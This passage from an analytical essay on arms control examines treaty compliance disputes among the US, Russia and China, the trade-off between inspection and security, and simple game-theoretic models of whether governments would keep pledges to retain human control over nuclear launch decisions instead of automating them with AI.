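The two cases are most alike in that a cheat can claim a legitimate purpose. The same laboratory can work on vaccines and weapons, so Moscow could describe its research as defensive. Likewise, software that assesses an attack for a president could also supply the signal for an automatic launch. An outsider who discovered the software would still have to find out what it was connected to.

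### Treaty disputes among the three powers

The United States has accused Russia of cheating on nuclear treaties while they were in force, and Russia has complained that the United States leaves agreements it no longer likes.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against long-range missiles. George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002, arguing that the United States needed protection from countries such as North Korea and Iran. The treaty allowed withdrawal, so this was not a violation. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and has since said that Russia developed some of its new nuclear weapons to counter American missile defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) lists an autonomous underwater system among these weapons, a description that fits Poseidon.

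The United States and Russia accused each other of cheating on the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The United States said that Russia had secretly built and deployed a banned missile, the SSC-8, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The Washington Times (2020) reported that the State Department accused Russia of violations and failures under nine agreements in all. Russia replied that the SSC-8's range was below the limit, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles, which Washington denied. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither government could use them to test the other's claim.

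The Russian complaint resembles the problem with launch software because it concerned what the launchers could do, not how many there were. American officials could truthfully say the launchers held only defensive missiles, but Russian officials could still worry about how quickly that might change.

When Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START in February 2023, he cited British and French nuclear weapons and the West's wish to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia in Ukraine. The State Department called the suspension "legally invalid". In his speech, Putin also accused the West of helping Ukraine to attack Russian bomber bases, and said it was absurd for Americans to expect to inspect such sites. The complaint suited a government that wanted to stop inspections, but it described a real risk, since an inspector at an air base might learn something useful for attacking it.

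New START had produced narrower disputes while the two countries were still exchanging data. In 2021 the State Department certified that Russia was complying, despite some "implementation-related questions", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The certification came with a report on compliance with a wider range of agreements. Russia's foreign ministry dismissed that report as "information noise", saying it lacked conclusive evidence and hid American failings.

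Disputes with China are more often about secrecy than about broken limits, because China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear forces. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China might have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030, but Beijing has not published its current total or a target. China says its promise never to use nuclear weapons first makes its intentions clear, and it has long treated openness about numbers as less important. In April 2026 its disarmament chief, Sun Xiaobo, rejected strategic stability talks as an American attempt "to shift the responsibility for nuclear disarmament to other countries", according to the Arms Control Association's *NPT Review Conference Falls at Last Hurdle*.

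Washington also has more specific suspicions. The Washington Times (2025) reported the State Department's complaint that nobody had verified the dismantling of a Chinese biological weapons programme, which the department said ran from the early 1950s to at least the late 1980s. The Washington Times (2026) reported that in February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior American official, accused China of underground explosions during a moratorium on nuclear testing. He also accused Russia of violations and said Donald Trump was prepared to resume American tests. Whether or not the charges are true, the American response shows that believing others are cheating can give a country a reason to abandon restraint.

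A July paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, goes further and claims that Beijing wants arms control on AI because it "intends to cheat". It argues that American law would make American companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would ensure that Chinese companies did not. Congress, courts and journalists would indeed make a secret violation harder to sustain in the United States than in China. But the claim about intent doesn't fit well with China's record on nuclear command. A government that planned to make promises and break them could have joined the Seoul blueprint or voted for resolution 80/23, and China did neither.

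### When inspection helps an attacker

Governments often refuse inspections that could ease this suspicion, even when they have nothing to hide. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains this refusal by a "transparency–security trade-off", in which monitoring has to reveal enough to catch a cheat, but what it reveals may also help the other side to attack.

In their model, one state can secretly arm while another tries to detect it. Leaving aside the lower value that each state puts on the future, the first state keeps an agreement if

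[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt. S is the benefit a state gets from the agreement and would lose by cheating. G is how much better off the state would be with the new weapon than if the rival had caught and punished it, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

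The left side includes λ because Coe and Vaynman assume that everyone learns at once when arming succeeds. That assumption is reasonable for a fleet of bombers, but a rival might never learn that a launch system had gained an automatic mode. Without that λ, and with no chance of detection, the left side falls to zero. The state would then keep its promise only if the automatic system cost more to build than it was worth to the state, in which case the state would not want the system anyway.

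Inspections make cheating easier to detect, but they can also expose military secrets. Coe and Vaynman show that an agreement which needs inspections is possible only if the least access that would deter cheating would also be safe to grant. Suppose Russia wanted an 80 per cent chance of finding an automatic trigger in the American command system, but the United States thought that any access giving Russia more than a 10 per cent chance would expose its bunkers and communications. No level of access would then satisfy both countries.

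Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of guilt and invaded in 2003. Between the two world wars, governments managed to limit large warships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces, because those limits would have required inspections.

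A nuclear command post has nearly every feature that makes the trade-off severe. It is a military site full of other secrets, the change to be detected is small, and the equipment has legitimate uses. New technology may not help much. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that small satellites and AI can improve both espionage and the monitoring of agreements, which can make a government less willing to accept either.

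Uppsala University (2026) argues from the history of arms control that verification requires rivals to trust each other at a moment when they are highly vulnerable to each other, and that the opportunity that existed at the end of the Cold War has closed. Coe and Vaynman think that with good enough monitoring, a state does not need to trust its rival to comply. But even in their model, the inspected state must be confident that the inspectors' government will not exploit what it learns.

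The same trade-off later arose with the biological weapons treaty. According to Whitehair and Brugger in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, governments began negotiating a compliance protocol in 1995, and the talks collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Ambassador Donald Mahley explained the rejection in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said visits to facilities would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk, yet would have almost no chance of finding a violation, because the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities.

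Mahley also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not give useful, accurate or complete information about biological work. This does not fit Coe and Vaynman's model, which assumes that inspectors with unlimited access would certainly detect cheating. Inspections may also fail to give such information about software that operators can delete before a visit. If so, governments could overcome their fear of spying and still be unable to reassure each other.

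### Why governments wait

Governments seldom agree on limits before anyone builds a system, though doing so might avoid this problem. Canfil (2019), in *Controlling Tomorrow*, attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology hides its work so that rivals cannot copy it, but because its rivals are secretive too, it cannot see how quickly they are catching up. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in use, and the leader is caught in a competition it cannot win. Canfil argues that early limits appeal only to unusually far-sighted states that expect to lose their lead soon. He supports the theory with studies of weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and with data on agreements since 1850.

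The argument applies well to AI for warning and advice. If Washington believes its software is better than China's, it has a reason to hide the details and refuse limits, and this secrecy gives Beijing a reason to assume the worst. The argument applies less well to automatic launch, since no government seems eager to protect a lead in automating that decision. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found this scenario "relatively easy to disavow", though without making formal commitments. It also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly, which leaves more time for agreements than the speed of AI development suggests.

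### Two games

Whether a pledge could survive without inspection depends on what each government would gain by breaking it. Two small games make the disagreement precise. The first is an assurance game, like the one that fits the reasoning of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, but with these payoffs:

| Its own choice | Rival keeps human control | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
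| Keep human control | 3 | 0 |
| Automate | 2 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the rival keeps human control. Keeping human control is then worth 3p on average, and automating is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Keeping human control is therefore at least as good as automating when p is one half or more.

The second game is a prisoner's dilemma, which differs from the first only in that a government that automates alone gets 4 instead of 2. If p is the probability that the rival keeps human control, automating has an expected value of 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, which is always one more than the 3p from keeping human control. Both governments therefore automate and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had kept their promises.

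A promise can help in the first game, but only if it changes the rival's beliefs. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 45 per cent chance that Washington is committed to human control, and otherwise expects it to automate. Suppose also that a committed government would sign a pledge 95 per cent of the time, and an uncommitted one 90 per cent of the time, because signing costs so little. After Washington signs, Beijing's estimate should rise only to 46 per cent:

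(0.45 × 0.95) / (0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.90) ≈ 0.46

Beijing would still put the chance that Washington is committed to the pledge at 45 per cent. That is below one half, so Beijing would automate. Now suppose Washington opens a command post to inspection, which a committed government would do 60 per cent of the time and an uncommitted one 20 per cent of the time. Beijing's estimate would rise to 71 per cent, and it would do better not to automate.

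In the second game, a government will keep human control only if it fears being caught and trusts its rival to do the same. If the rival detects secret automation with probability d and responds by automating too, the cheat's payoff falls from 4 to 1. The expected payoff from cheating on a faithful rival is then 4 − 3d, which is less than 3 once d is more than one third. If d is one half, keeping human control becomes the better choice when p is at least two thirds. Imperfect inspection can therefore make a pledge work, but the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe may keep the chance of detection below even one in three.

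### Which game the three governments are playing

Some people argue that countries would largely keep a pledge on human control without outside enforcement, because their leaders already have their own reasons to want control of nuclear weapons. In all three countries the launch decision belongs to the top leadership, a point Russia stressed in the 2026 assurance quoted by the Arms Control Association. An autocrat who fears a coup has particular reason not to build a system that could launch missiles without his personal order.

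If leaders valued control enough, they would keep it even when a rival automated. In the first game, the payoff for being the only one to refrain would then be more than 1 instead of 0. Keeping human control would always be best, and a pledge would add little except reassurance. With the original payoffs, the pledge is self-enforcing only while each side thinks the other will probably keep it.

Not every leader wants this control as much as the argument assumes. Zilinskas quotes a Soviet general who recalled that Leonid Brezhnev would tremble when an exercise required a decision on nuclear weapons, and that he ceded control over military decisions to the defence minister. Brezhnev gave that power to a person, but a leader who dreads the decision might also find an automatic system attractive.

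People who expect cheating point to the fear of decapitation and the short time to respond. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (2025), a study by the Dutch research institute HCSS, lists delegating launch authority as a way to ensure a prompt second strike. Perimeter is the best evidence that this fear can change a command system. But the Soviet Union still seems to have left the final decision to its officers, even though it had the fear that the second game requires.

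Secrecy also reduces the reward for cheating. A state could hardly threaten a rival with a hidden automatic system, and announcing the system would openly break the pledge. The main gain would be assured retaliation, which is worth less to a country with missile submarines at sea. China still stores most of its warheads separately from its missiles, so an automatic trigger there would have few armed missiles to fire on an ordinary day. That could change as China fills its new silos and puts more missiles on alert.

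The evidence therefore suggests that peacetime launch decisions resemble the first game, most clearly for the United States and least clearly for Russia. The payoffs could change in a crisis, because a leader who expected to be killed within the hour might value an automatic system far more.

AI for warning and advice looks more like the second game. Better software could give a government an advantage even if its rivals didn't know about it, and leaders could use it and still make the final decision themselves. Lonergan quotes Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins". A rival would have good reason to doubt that a government that believes this would give up useful warning software because it had promised to.
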